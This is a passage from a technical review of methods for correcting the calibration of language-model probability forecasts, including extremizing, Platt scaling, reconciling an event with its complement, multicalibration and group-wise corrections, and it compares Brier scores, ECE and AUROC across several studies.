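Extremizing also made some contradictions between forecasts worse. If a model gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite, the total is 120%. Multiplying the log odds by √3 raises both forecasts to 67% and the total to 134%. In the test, the average squared difference between such totals and 100% rose by 61%. The wording of the question affected accuracy more than the coefficient did. When Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 about the opposite of each event, its Brier score was 0.1765, compared with 0.1517 for the original questions, although both sets covered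 the same events.

Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* offers weaker evidence from a survey of bot makers in the spring 2026 tournament. It compared 33 features of the bots with their scores. Bots that extremized their forecasts tended to score lower (r = −0.30, p = 0.055, 41 bots), but with so many features the result could easily be chance, and none of the 33 correlations was significant after adjustment. Makers of weaker bots may also be more inclined to try extremizing. Correlations like these can also differ between surveys. Capping forecasts at a maximum and minimum went with better scores among prize winners in an earlier survey (r = 0.48), but not in the spring survey (r = −0.03).

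The tournament's logarithmic scoring rule may matter too. Extremizing 97% gives 99.8%, and if the event does not happen, the logarithmic loss is 6.0 instead of 3.5. A coefficient that does well on the Brier score can therefore lose points under this rule.

The four tests with outcomes differ in more than the model:

| System | Questions | Correction | Effect on Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 539 | 177 past questions | Platt scaling | 0.0999 to 0.0934 |
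| AIA Forecaster, using o3 | 498 past questions | Slope fixed at √3 | 0.1140 to 0.1076 |
| Tournament bots | Yes-or-no questions from two tournaments | Fitted logistic map | Better by 0.016 |
| GPT-5.1 with web search | 1,587 past questions | Slope fixed at √3 | 0.1517 to 0.1542 |

### Why the same coefficient helped o3 and hurt GPT-5.1

The most plausible explanation is that the researchers corrected different kinds of forecast. The AIA Forecaster combined ten runs before applying its correction. Yuan and colleagues describe their input as a single run in one place and as an average in another, but its score of 0.1517 matches the single run, while the ten-run average scored 0.1417. Neyman and Roughgarden's formula gives a factor of 1 for a single forecast, which leaves it unchanged. Noise also supports this explanation, because it makes single runs more extreme than they should be.

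The published scores allow a rough estimate of that noise. The expected Brier score of a single run exceeds that of a ten-run average by nine tenths of the variance between runs. For GPT-5.1 the difference is 0.0100, which implies a standard deviation of about 10.5 points between runs on the same question. For o3 the standard deviation is 7 or 8 points, depending on which of two published single-run scores one uses. If GPT-5.1's noise-free forecasts had a standard deviation of 25 points across questions, noise would reduce the slope for single runs by about 15%. A forecaster that needed a slope of 1.2 without noise would need almost no correction with that noise, and a slope of √3 would overcorrect badly.

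Yuan and colleagues did not apply the coefficient to the ten-run average, so this explanation remains untested. They also did not fit a slope and intercept to GPT-5.1's forecasts, which would have shown whether the model was hedging less than o3, hedging by a small amount, or making a different error. The model may have been making a different error, with forecasts that were somewhat too high, because multiplying every forecast by the same number below 1 improved the Brier score by 1.2%. But this also lowers high forecasts that are too extreme, so the improvement doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high overall or too extreme.

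The prompt may have contributed, because it described GPT-5.1 as a well-calibrated forecaster and included a warning that the scoring would penalize overconfidence. The questions also differed in date, difficulty and mix of sources. To separate these causes, researchers could give both models the same questions, prompt and search tools, then fit a slope and intercept to single runs and to averages.

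Until someone runs that test, √3 remains a candidate to check against past forecasts. A practitioner with enough resolved questions can estimate the slope and intercept by fitting Platt scaling to the averaged forecasts. Fitting a separate map for each source may help if forecasts on market questions and dataset questions have different errors.

### Comparing a corrected model with human forecasters

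Correction can determine whether a model appears to forecast better than people. Platt scaling improved 539's Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934, which moved it from behind the human crowd's 0.0952 to ahead of it. Critics objected that nobody had applied the same correction to the crowd. The correction improved the model's score by 0.0065, but its final lead was only 0.0018, so a much smaller improvement in the crowd's score would have erased the lead. Metaculus also notes that the model may have seen outcomes in its search results, and that an informal test on other questions did not reproduce its performance.

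The AIA Forecaster faces the same objection. It was compared with a panel of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, with an average of eight per question. The panel's median forecast scored 0.1110, and lower scores are better. The AIA Forecaster did worse than the panel with a simple average (0.1140) and better as a complete system (0.1076), but the complete system's lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

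Alur and colleagues accept that a fair comparison arguably requires correcting both sets of forecasts, and they also tried a range of coefficients on the superforecasters' forecasts. The superforecasters did best with a coefficient of 1.72, but the AIA Forecaster still scored better with its fixed coefficient of √3. This test favours the superforecasters, because their coefficient was the best one in hindsight, while the AIA Forecaster's came from earlier theory. The test shows that the AIA Forecaster did not lead only because its forecasts alone were corrected, but it does not make the remaining lead statistically reliable. A coefficient alone also cannot correct a general lean towards yes or no in either set of forecasts.

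The superforecasters' forecasts also needed extremizing on these questions, with a best coefficient of 1.72, so the AIA Forecaster's high coefficient is not by itself evidence that post-training made the model hedge. The superforecasters' result could come from pooling partial information, or from a month in which likely events happened unusually often. The AIA Forecaster's best coefficient was higher, at 2.27, so the model may also be hedging. But both coefficients come from the same 498 questions, many of which resolved over the same weeks.

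Whether to correct the forecasts depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing a forecasting service cares about the final numbers, so the model and the panel should each use the best correction that could have been fitted beforehand. Comparing AUROC to see which is better at telling likely events from unlikely ones doesn't require correcting the forecasts, because a correction map with a positive slope leaves AUROC unchanged.

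Live tournaments avoid the leaks that can affect tests on past questions. In Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament, a team of ten bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. The organizers chose the bots by their results on other questions and combined each team's forecasts by the same rules, taking the median for yes-or-no questions. The bots' average score relative to the professionals was −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), which means that they gave, on a geometric average, about 1.2% less probability to what happened. A year earlier the score was −20.03, or about 18% less.

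Teams can differ in calibration even when their forecasts are pooled the same way, because the right slope depends on how much information a team's members share. The professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots worked separately, though many used similar models, and some makers extremized their bots' forecasts before submitting them. Fitting a slope and intercept to each team's median on earlier questions, then applying them to the next tournament, would show how much of the remaining gap is due to calibration.

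## Correcting with few or no known outcomes

A new forecasting service, or one that asks about events in 2035, has no known outcomes to fit a correction map to. It can use the rules of probability, a second model with better calibration, or forecasters' expectations of one another's forecasts. Each method replaces outcomes with an assumption about where the error comes from and fails if that assumption is false.

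### Asking about an event and its complement

Suppose a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and, in a separate request, a 15% chance of failure, an example from Cho and Koshiyama. The two numbers add up to 85% instead of 100%. Write them as $s^+$ and $s^-$, between 0 and 1. The right way to reconcile them depends on the error they share:

| Assumed error | Corrected chance of the event | 70% and 15% | 2% and 90% |
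|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers are off by the same number of points | Average of $s^+$ and $1-s^-$ | 77.5% | 6% |
| Both log-odds are off by the same amount | Average of the log-odds of $s^+$ and $1-s^-$ | 78% | 4.5% |
| Both numbers are off by the same factor | $s^+/(s^++s^-)$ | 82% | 2.2% |

Each assumption has two unknowns, the unbiased probability and the size of the error, so it fits any pair of numbers exactly, and we can't tell from the pair which assumption is right. The choice matters most for rare events, where the three answers can differ by a factor of almost three.

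Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, prove that plain averaging gives a better Brier score than the two wordings have on average, regardless of the error model or the outcome. The gain is $(s^++s^--1)^2/4$, which is 0.0056 in the startup example. Averaging the log-odds gives the same kind of guarantee for the logarithmic score. Dividing by the sum gives neither guarantee. If the startup fails, the resulting forecast of 82% scores worse than the two original forecasts do on average.

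The guarantee compares the average with a wording chosen at random, so the average can still be worse than the better wording when one is much better than the other. In Imel and Qi's tests, the small model Llama 3.2 3B had a Brier score of 0.071 on the original claims and 0.345 on their complements without averaging. Averaging each pair would beat the original wording only if the two probabilities in a pair typically added up to a total more than about 74 percentage points away from 100%.

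These tests covered three small open models in simulations where each model also saw other agents' probabilities. Replacing a claim with its complement changed the answers two to ten times as much as paraphrasing it did. Repeated sampling did not remove the discrepancy, so random noise was not the main cause. When the averaged numbers were used in later rounds, they ended up more accurate than the answers to the better original wording for only one of the three models.

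A tendency to agree with any statement, which survey researchers call acquiescence, would push both numbers up. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for this tendency in models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports the opposite, a lean towards "No" in English, which would push both numbers down. Reconciling the two numbers can cancel either tendency if it affects both questions equally.

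### Coherent numbers can still be miscalibrated

Probabilities are *coherent* if they obey the laws of probability. A model that gives 90% to each of 100 events and 10% to each complement is coherent, even if only 70 of the events happen. None of the three rules above would change its forecasts.

The log-odds version shows exactly what a complement pair can reveal. Suppose the model shifts its log-odds by $a$ towards whichever outcome the question names, and stretches them by a factor $b$. If $L$ is the log-odds of the true chance, the two stated numbers have log-odds of

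$$a + bL \quad\text{and}\quad a - bL .$$

Half the difference between the log odds for a question and its negation is $bL$, so combining the two answers this way removes the shift but leaves the stretch. It also doesn't correct a bias towards good news, which can leave the two probabilities adding up to 100%. Correcting either remaining error requires known outcomes. If the stretch is the only error left, temperature scaling can estimate it from a fairly small set of questions with known outcomes.

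Coherence is more useful for comparing models than for correcting them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's stock returns and calculated the profit that someone betting at the stated probabilities could guarantee. This measure of incoherence varied about a hundredfold between models, while their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

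Making a model more coherent may not make it more accurate, despite that correlation. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, also found that more consistent forecasters had better Brier scores. They then built a forecaster that asked related questions and adjusted the answers to agree. The adjustment improved consistency on the rules it targeted, but not on other rules, and did not make the forecasts more accurate.

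Reconciling two forecasts can spread an error from one to the other. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, but the second can't be more likely than the first. The smallest change that removes the contradiction sets both to 45%, which makes the first forecast worse if 40% was right.

Calibrated confidence levels can also be logically inconsistent. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. Common methods of reducing calibration error left these inconsistencies unchanged.

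### Normalizing over rival answers

A factual question usually has many possible wrong answers, so the complement of any one answer is less informative than a list of specific rivals. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, have the model generate these rivals. Their method, DINCo, targets *suggestibility*, a model's tendency to give a claim more confidence just because it is in the prompt. A model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

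Wang and Stengel-Eskin assume that suggestibility multiplies the confidence in all rival answers to a question by the same factor. If the rivals cover every possibility, the undistorted numbers add up to 1, so the sum of the stated numbers equals that factor. This is the assumption behind dividing by the sum in the startup example. The procedure has five steps:

1. The model answers the question and then generates several rival answers.
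2. In a separate prompt for each answer, the model gives its confidence that the answer is correct.
3. A small language-inference model, which judges whether one statement implies or contradicts another, gives less weight to rivals that repeat each other or are compatible with the main answer.
4. The software divides the main answer's confidence by the weighted total, or by 1 if the total is smaller.
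5. It averages the result with the share of sampled answers that agree with the main one.

With $s_0$ for the main answer's confidence, $s_j$ for each rival's and $w_j$ for its weight, the fourth step gives

$$\frac{s_0}{\max\left(1,\; s_0+\sum_j w_j s_j\right)} .$$

Suppose a model gives its main answer 90% confidence and three alternatives 60%, 40% and 40%, but the last two are the same answer in different words. Each of those two counts half, so the total is 190% and the main answer's normalized confidence is 90/190, or 47%. If two of five sampled answers match the main one, averaging that 40% agreement with the 47% gives a final confidence of 44%.

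The minimum divisor of 1 allows for a list that lacks the right answer. It also prevents normalization from raising confidence, so normalization can't correct an underconfident model.

The separate prompts are essential. Andrews and Sarkar found that asking one model about all 14 events in a single query removed almost all of its incoherence. But as Wang and Stengel-Eskin point out, a model that sees all the options together can use arithmetic to make its numbers add up, in which case the total gives no information about suggestibility.

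On 1,000 trivia questions, the totals for Qwen3-8B were higher on average when its answer was wrong, as the suggestibility hypothesis predicts. Normalization lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.240 to 0.171, and adding agreement lowered it to 0.097. AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.853 with normalization and to 0.879 with agreement added. Normalization can raise AUROC because each question has its own divisor, which can change the order of the answers. A correction map with a positive slope cannot change that order. Without the weights for overlapping rivals, normalization raised the ECE to 0.358.

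These trivia results used the token probability of "Yes" when the model judged an answer, not a written number. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested a text-only version on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions:

| Method | GPT-4.1: ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash: ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several guesses with stated confidence in one response | 0.338 | 0.337 | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.511 | 0.566 |
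| Agreement between samples | 0.220 | 0.252 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.212 | 0.748 |
| Normalization, text only | 0.213 | 0.270 | 0.607 | 0.208 | 0.262 | 0.595 |
| Normalization and agreement, text only | 0.161 | 0.251 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.199 | 0.697 |
| Normalization and agreement, with token probabilities | 0.089 | 0.183 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.174 | 0.762 |

The text-only version had a lower ECE than agreement alone, but it ranked answers worse for both models, and its Brier score was no better for GPT-4.1. Someone with text-only access who wants to pick out the most reliable answers may therefore do better by counting agreement. The method also does little to correct a confident wrong answer. If a model gives 95% to a wrong answer and almost nothing to the alternatives, the total is close to 1, so the confidence barely changes.

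### Borrowing calibration from the base model

A base model's token probabilities tend to be well calibrated, but post-training often makes them overconfident. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the base model in place of known answers. Its method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment, gives both models the same multiple-choice questions and keeps only those on which they choose the same option. It then fits the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

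When the base model and the post-trained model choose the same option, they are both right or both wrong, so the base model's confidence, if calibrated, is a fair estimate of how often the post-trained model is right on such questions. When they disagree, the base model's confidence is about a different answer and can't be used as that estimate.

Including questions on which the two models disagree pushes the temperature too high. Suppose that, on a question with two options, the base model gives A 60% and B 40%, while the post-trained model gives B 90%. No temperature can bring B below 50%, so an infinite temperature comes closest to 40%. Many such questions would lower the post-trained model's confidence even where it is usually right. Luo and colleagues state that, for any number of options, the best temperature is infinite if the base model gives the post-trained model's choice less than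 an equal share of the probability. With more than two options, however, the probabilities of the other options can keep the best temperature finite.

Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, the method reduced the average ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 23.7% to 8.6%. Temperature scaling reached 9.7%, but it had only a small set of labelled questions per subject. The base model used as the reference can also come from another developer. With Gemma 3 12B's base version, GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions fell from 21.2% to 7.0%, and its Brier score improved from 0.216 to 0.148.

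The method assumes that the base model is calibrated on the questions at hand, and that a temperature fitted on questions where the models agree also works for those where they disagree. The second assumption is doubtful if the models disagree mostly on harder questions.

The method also requires token probabilities from both models, so it can't be used through a chat window that returns only text. A practitioner could try fitting a map from the closed model's stated confidence to an open base model's token confidence, again using only questions that both models answer the same way. Luo and colleagues did not test this, and fitting the map to a few dozen known outcomes would be safer.

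### Estimating the prior from beliefs about others

Extremizing an average forecast moves it away from 50%, which is wrong if the forecasters started from a different prior. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Meta-beliefs* (Peker and Wilkening, 2024) estimates that prior for a single question without past data. Each forecaster gives a probability and a *meta-prediction*, the average they expect the other forecasters to give.

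A forecaster with strong private evidence expects the others to have seen weaker or different evidence, so the meta-prediction lies between the forecaster's own probability and the prior. A forecaster with no private evidence should give the prior for both. In Peker and Wilkening's model, the meta-predictions $M$ lie on a straight line when plotted against the forecasts $P$:

$$M = c + mP, \qquad \text{prior} = \frac{c}{1-m},$$

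where the second formula gives the point at which the two are equal. If forecasters at 50% expect an average of 62%, and forecasters at 80% expect 74%, then $m$ is 0.4, $c$ is 0.42 and the prior is 70%.

If the average forecast on that question is 60%, multiplying its log-odds distance from the estimated prior by √3 lowers the forecast to 52%, whereas multiplying its distance from 50% would raise it to 67%.

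In experiments with people on general knowledge, sports and art prices, the method generally gave better calibration than several other ways of using meta-predictions. It estimates only the starting point, so the user still has to choose a factor that sets how far to move. Peker and Wilkening took theirs from earlier research.

The model also assumes that all forecasters share a prior, report honestly, and receive evidence that is independent once the true state is fixed. Ten runs of one language model with the same search results don't meet the last condition, because they differ mostly by chance. Several models that search different sources would come closer to meeting it, but Peker and Wilkening tested only people.

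### Showing the model its own record

With a few dozen known answers, a practitioner can put the model's record on them into the prompt instead of fitting a recalibration map. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first have the model answer 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and state its confidence each time. A logarithmic rule scores each answer. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87; at 99%, a right answer earns 60 and a wrong one loses 187.

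The software then writes out every round with the score, the running accuracy, the average confidence and a label such as "overconfident". It places this record before each new question and tells the model to think step by step. Fang and colleagues separated the effects of the record and the reasoning on four models and three sets of questions:

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
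| Question only | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
| With the record | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.658 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
| With both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 |

Most of the improvement came from reasoning, which greatly raised accuracy and brought it closer to the high stated confidence. The record lowered the ECE by only 0.03 to 0.04, with or without reasoning.

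The scoring rule seems to matter little. Fang and colleagues also tried a rule that adds points for a right answer and subtracts the same number for a wrong one, and the ECE was only 0.011 worse on average. This rule isn't strictly proper, though they call it that. Whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong, stating the highest confidence allowed gives the best expected score. If the incentive were driving the improvement, this rule should have encouraged overconfidence. The models more likely responded to the description of their past errors.

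Ten rounds worked about as well as 50, but 100 rounds raised the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B on one set of questions from 0.329 to 0.382. The method so needs few outcomes, and it works with text-only access. Fang and colleagues did not compare it with a map fitted to the same 50 answers, so it is unclear which would correct confidence better with them. Adding the record changes the prompt, so any existing map needs refitting.

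### Asking for several estimates at once

Another approach that needs no outcomes asks the model for several estimates in one response and averages them. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, requested five estimates, each with a weight for how likely the model considered it. The experiments covered known biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. The 45 preregistered tests measured either the biases themselves or the effect of the new format, and only 11 confirmed an effect in either direction.

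Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as meaningful, and it was harmful. After learning that an event has happened, a model should give it a probability near 100%. Asking GPT-OSS-120B for five estimates moved its probabilities about 10 points further from 100%, while the same format moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's about 4 points closer.

A follow-up experiment measured the effect of requesting weights separately from the effect of using them in the average. Requesting weights increased the average error by 2.8 points on problems that required updating a probability and by 2.1 points on problems with positive or negative framing. Using the weights instead of a simple average changed these errors by less than 0.1 point. The added error therefore came from the longer request, which changed the estimates, so no later calculation with the weights could remove it.

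Jhang also tested questions with three options that covered every possibility. Having the model rate all three together and then scaling the numbers to add up to 100% reduced the error in the probabilities, but Jhang could not confirm that the model picked the right option more often.

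## Using the question as well as the number

With hundreds or thousands of known outcomes, a practitioner can identify which kinds of question the model answers better or worse than its stated confidence suggests. The correction can then depend on the question as well as the stated confidence, instead of using a single map for all questions, so two answers stated at 80% can be adjusted by different amounts.

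### Calibrated overall, wrong within groups

Suppose a model states 80% confidence on 100 history questions and 100 law questions, and gets 95 of the history questions and 65 of the law questions right. It is right on 160 of the 200 questions, so the stated 80% is calibrated overall and an ordinary correction map would not change it. But 80% is 15 points too low for history and 15 points too high for law. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024) use an example with the same rates in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* to argue that calibration averaged over every subject is of little use to someone who asks about only one.

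Stating 80% for all 200 answers gives a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Stating 95% for history and 65% for law gives

$$\tfrac12(0.95\times0.05)+\tfrac12(0.65\times0.35)=0.1375,$$

which is better by 0.0225, the square of the 15-point error. For any two groups of equal size whose rates differ by $D$, the gain is $D^2/4$.

This avoidable error is the *grouping loss*. Let $S$ be the stated number, $Q$ the true chance that the particular answer is right, and $C$ the average of $Q$ over all answers with the same stated number. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, use a decomposition that for the Brier score reads

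$$\mathbb E[(S-Y)^2]=\underbrace{\mathbb E[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}} .$$

An ordinary map gives every answer stated at 80% confidence the same new number, so it can remove only the calibration loss and cannot raise resolution. A map that also uses the question's subject can give those answers different numbers, which raises resolution by exactly the grouping loss it removes. In the example, resolution rises from 0 to 0.0225 and AUROC from 0.5 to 0.73.

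Chen and colleagues asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how much its repeated answers agreed. The reliability curve for the whole set was close to the diagonal. But when they split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and far off for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

For stated confidence, however, ordinary miscalibration was a much larger problem than grouping loss in the same study. Mistral's highest grouping loss was 0.096, on questions about who composed a song, while its calibration loss on the same questions was 0.947 (on the original Brier scale, which runs from 0 to 2). The estimate of grouping loss is a lower bound, since it counts only the differences between groups that the researchers could identify. Even so, a single map should come first, and corrections by group should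 be used only if they improve on it.

### Separate corrections and partial pooling

One remedy is to fit a separate map for each group, which Chen and colleagues call reconfidencing. They defined groups by features such as nationality, or used a decision tree to find them from the model's internal representation of the question. Separate maps improved the Brier score and the grouping loss, but left less data for fitting each map.

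A calculation for a single confidence level shows when splitting the data is worthwhile. Using two observed frequencies instead of one removes the grouping loss but adds estimation error, which shrinks as the number of calibration answers grows. For two equally large groups that average 80%, the two effects balance at these sample sizes:

| True rates in the two groups | Brier gain from perfect separate corrections | Calibration answers needed to break even |
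|---|---|---|
| 95% and 65% | 0.0225 | about 5 |
| 85% and 75% | 0.0025 | about 60 |
| 82% and 78% | 0.0004 | about 400 |

More groups need more data. Sixteen groups with a typical deviation of 5 points from the average would need about 940 answers at that one level. A large difference between two subjects therefore takes relatively little data to correct, while small differences among many subjects may never be worth the data needed to correct them.

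*Partial pooling* is a compromise in which each group gets its own correction, but a group with little data stays close to the overall one. Murphy used it in *hierarchical Platt scaling*, which adds an offset $\delta_s$ for each source of questions to the usual slope and intercept:

$$g(p,s)=\sigma\!\left(a\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b+\delta_s\right).$$

The fit minimizes the logarithmic loss plus a penalty $\lambda\sum_s\delta_s^2$, with $\lambda$ set to 1. In the history and law example, where the observed success rates are 95% and 65%, the penalized fit gives 89% for history and 71% for law with 20 answers per subject, and 94% and 66% with 200. These figures are based on the loss summed over all answers. If the software averages the loss instead, the same $\lambda$ has a far stronger effect, and with 20 answers per subject both estimates stay within one percentage point of 80%.

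Murphy's gains were small. Murphy reports the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. In preliminary tests with the model Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling raised the index by 1.48 points when the model did not see market prices, and the hierarchical version raised it by 1.80. When the model saw prices, the gains were 0.72 and 0.98. Around an index of 70, the hierarchical version's extra 0.3 points correspond to an improvement of about 0.002 in Brier score. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no statistically clear overall gain from calibration.

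How questions are grouped may limit such a method. Murphy's nine sources included Wikipedia, whose questions ranged from whether a vaccine would exist soon (almost never yes) to whether a swimming record would stand (yes 99% of the time). If a model's errors differ between these types, one offset for Wikipedia can't correct both. An offset also moves all of a source's forecasts in the same direction, so a source whose forecasts are too extreme in both directions needs its own slope.

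Manggala and colleagues let both the intercept and the slope vary by group, and formed the groups automatically. A small language model, DistilBERT, turned each question and answer into a list of 768 numbers, and a tree divided these lists into groups with similar content. The researchers fitted a partially pooled logistic curve to half of the calibration data, applied it to the other half, and averaged the fitted values within bins of stated confidence, separately for each group.

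The table gives their results for stated percentages on MMLU. The error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy within regions, so lower is better.

| Correction | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.636 |
| Histogram binning, one map for all questions | 0.352 | 0.352 |
| Platt scaling, one map for all questions | 0.258 | 0.228 |
| Histogram binning in each region | 0.197 | 0.197 |
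| One logistic curve, then bins in each region | 0.160 | 0.161 |
| Partially pooled logistic curves, then bins in each region | 0.149 | 0.151 |

Platt scaling alone removed most of the error, and partial pooling improved on a shared curve by only about 0.01. The measure also favours the regional methods, because it uses the regions they were fitted to.

Manggala and colleagues also report better selective answering, but their measure depends on the size of the confidence numbers as well as their order. It averages the accuracy of the answers above each confidence threshold from 0 to 1. For Mistral, Platt scaling cut this score from 0.255 to 0.126, although Platt scaling with a positive slope leaves the order unchanged. The rise to 0.306 with partial pooling is therefore weak evidence of better ranking.

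Guaranteeing a small error for every group takes a lot of data. To keep the error below 10 points in all bins at once with high probability, whatever the data look like, Manggala and colleagues recommend about 300 answers per bin when there are 1,000 in total. That allows only three bins across all the groups. The typical error with 300 answers is much smaller, about 2 points, so a practitioner who can accept a large error in an occasional bin can use more bins.

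### Multicalibration

Groups often overlap. A question can be about law, be long and require a calculation, and separate maps for these three groups would give it three different corrections. *Multicalibration* requires a single set of forecasts to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, at every forecast level. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, describe an algorithm that achieves this approximately by repeated patching:

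1. Round all the scores to a grid, such as multiples of 5%.
2. For every combination of a group and a score, compute the share $P$ of all answers that fall in it and the average error $\Delta$, which is the observed frequency minus the score.
3. Find the combination with the largest $P\Delta^2$ and add $\Delta$ to the scores of its answers.
4. Round again and repeat until the error in every group is below a chosen tolerance.

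Before rounding, each patch improves the Brier score on the calibration data by $P\Delta^2$. The score cannot improve forever, so the process must stop. With a tolerance of $\alpha$ and a grid spacing of at most $\alpha$, it takes fewer than $4/\alpha^2$ rounds.

Suppose each history or law question is also either short or long, with 100 questions of each combination, and the list contains four groups: history, law, short and long.

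| Questions | Observed frequency | Original score | After patching history and law | After patching short and long at 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 98% | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Long history | 92% | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Short law | 75% | 80% | 65% | 75% |
| Long law | 55% | 80% | 65% | 55% |

The first two patches move history to 95% and law to 65%. Among the answers now at 65%, the scores are 10 points too low for short questions and 10 points too high for long ones, and two more patches correct them. The list has no group for short law questions, but a patch can target them because they are now the only short questions at 65%. The four patches improve the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1325. The history scores are still off by 3 points. Patching them would give 98% and 92%, which a 5% grid rounds to 100% and 90%, still off by 2 points.

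The same flexibility makes the algorithm prone to overfitting, because a combination of group and score may contain only a few answers. Detommaso and colleagues therefore patch larger sets, such as all the scores in a group at or below a given level. They also refit a slope and intercept on the log-odds instead of adding a constant. They stop when the next set would be too small or when the Brier score on held-out data no longer improves.

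They tested the algorithms on four older open models, using the probability each model assigned to the token "True" when it judged an answer. The groups in this comparison came from clustering the questions by content. The table gives the average Brier scores on three of the six datasets.

| Method | MMLU | BigBench | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.3045 | 0.3242 | 0.2802 |
| One slope and intercept on the log-odds | 0.2281 | 0.2459 | 0.2008 |
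| Basic multicalibration | 0.2517 | 0.2588 | 0.2078 |
| Multicalibration with the safeguards | 0.2254 | 0.2416 | 0.1974 |
| Logistic regression with an offset for each group | 0.2239 | 0.2432 | 0.1976 |

The basic algorithm did worse than a single slope and intercept on all six datasets. With the safeguards, it did better on four, by at most 0.0043, and tied on the other two. Logistic regression with group offsets did about as well and is much simpler to fit and inspect. It makes the average forecast correct in each group, but not at each forecast level within a group.

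Multicalibration was more clearly useful within subjects. In another test, on MMLU, a language model answered yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it involved mathematics, and the answers defined the groups. The version with safeguards had a lower squared calibration error than a single slope and intercept in all 16 subject areas, although the difference was often small (0.0085 against 0.0096 in law). A service that has promised reliable numbers for each subject may find this improvement worthwhile even if the overall score barely changes. The guarantee covers only the listed groups and only questions like those in the calibration set.

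### Self-reflection as an extra input

The extra information can also come from the model itself. Sicilia and Alikhani (2025) propose *adaptive Platt scaling* in *Adaptive Platt Scaling with Causal Interpretations for Self-Reflective Language Model Uncertainty Estimates*. The method has the model reflect on its answer and compares that judgement with its original prediction. Despite its name, it is a form of temperature scaling, and the comparison helps set the correction. Two answers with the same initial confidence can therefore receive different corrections if the model's reflection supports one more than the other. Sicilia and Alikhani treat the change from prediction to reflection as a shift between two data distributions, and report better calibration on question-answering tasks that require reasoning.

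Self-reflection needs no predefined groups, but it takes an additional request for each answer. It can raise resolution only if the model's reflections contain information that the original number lacks. If they support right and wrong answers equally strongly, they don't help the correction distinguish between them.

### A small model that corrects a large one

The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator replaces the formula with a language model. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to take the text of a forecasting question and another model's stated probability, and to output a probability distribution over the chance of the event. This distribution is a mixture of five beta distributions, which are flexible curves between 0 and 1. Its mean is the corrected forecast, and its variance measures how uncertain that forecast is.

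Outcomes alone can train the mean of the model's distribution but not its width. A beta distribution with parameters 30 and 20 and one with parameters 3 and 2 both have a mean of 60%, so they receive the same logarithmic score, although the second is much wider. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the output to match the spread of human forecasts, using individual people's forecasts for Metaculus questions and the range of prices over time for the prediction market Polymarket.

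They collected 11,355 resolved questions and split them by date into 7,824 for training, 1,917 for validation and 1,614 for testing. The table compares Brier scores, with AUROC in brackets.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated forecast | 0.146 (0.723) | 0.157 (0.655) | 0.158 (0.661) | 0.185 (0.633) |
| Average of 3 runs (Claude) or 10 (others) | 0.143 (0.736) | 0.151 (0.669) | 0.143 (0.700) | 0.169 (0.661) |
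| Platt scaling | 0.129 (0.723) | 0.139 (0.655) | 0.142 (0.661) | 0.151 (0.633) |
| Isotonic regression | 0.129 (0.724) | 0.138 (0.654) | 0.137 (0.662) | 0.141 (0.638) |
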